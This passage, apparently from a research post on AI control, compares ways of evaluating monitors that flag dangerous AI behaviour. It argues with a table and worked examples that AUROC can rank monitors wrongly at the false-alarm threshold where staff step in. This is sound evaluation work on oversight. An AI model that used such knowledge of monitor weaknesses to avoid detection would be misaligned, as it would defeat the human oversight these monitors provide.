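
| Measure | 2% threshold (B is better) | 7% threshold (A is better) |
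|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 96% | 4% |
| Regret at the threshold | 85% | 99% |

At 2%, AUROC is the more reliable guide because it ranks B higher, which happens to be correct, and the difference is easier to detect. At 7%, AUROC is almost always wrong, and a larger test would make it wrong even more consistently, because it would estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

AUROC's steadiness is also less of an advantage than it looks, because although its margin of error is small, the differences between monitors' AUROCs are small too. Suppose two monitors' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the monitors detect 57% and 75% of dangerous cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their AUROCs are then 0.961 and 0.983. With 50 dangerous cases and thousands of safe ones, the difference in detection is about 1.9 times its standard error, while the difference in AUROC is only about 1.6 times its own.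 On Gao's high-stakes prompts, the combined monitor and the text monitor had similar AUROCs, but the combined monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget was clearly higher, with a 95% interval of 15 to 43 percentage points for the difference.

A developer whose test can't separate two monitors at the relevant threshold can collect more dangerous cases or choose the cheaper monitor. AUROC is a reasonable tiebreaker if separate evidence, such as results from a larger test on similar attacks, indicates that the ROC curves don't cross. Without that evidence, the monitor with a clearly higher AUROC may still be worse at the threshold where staff step in.
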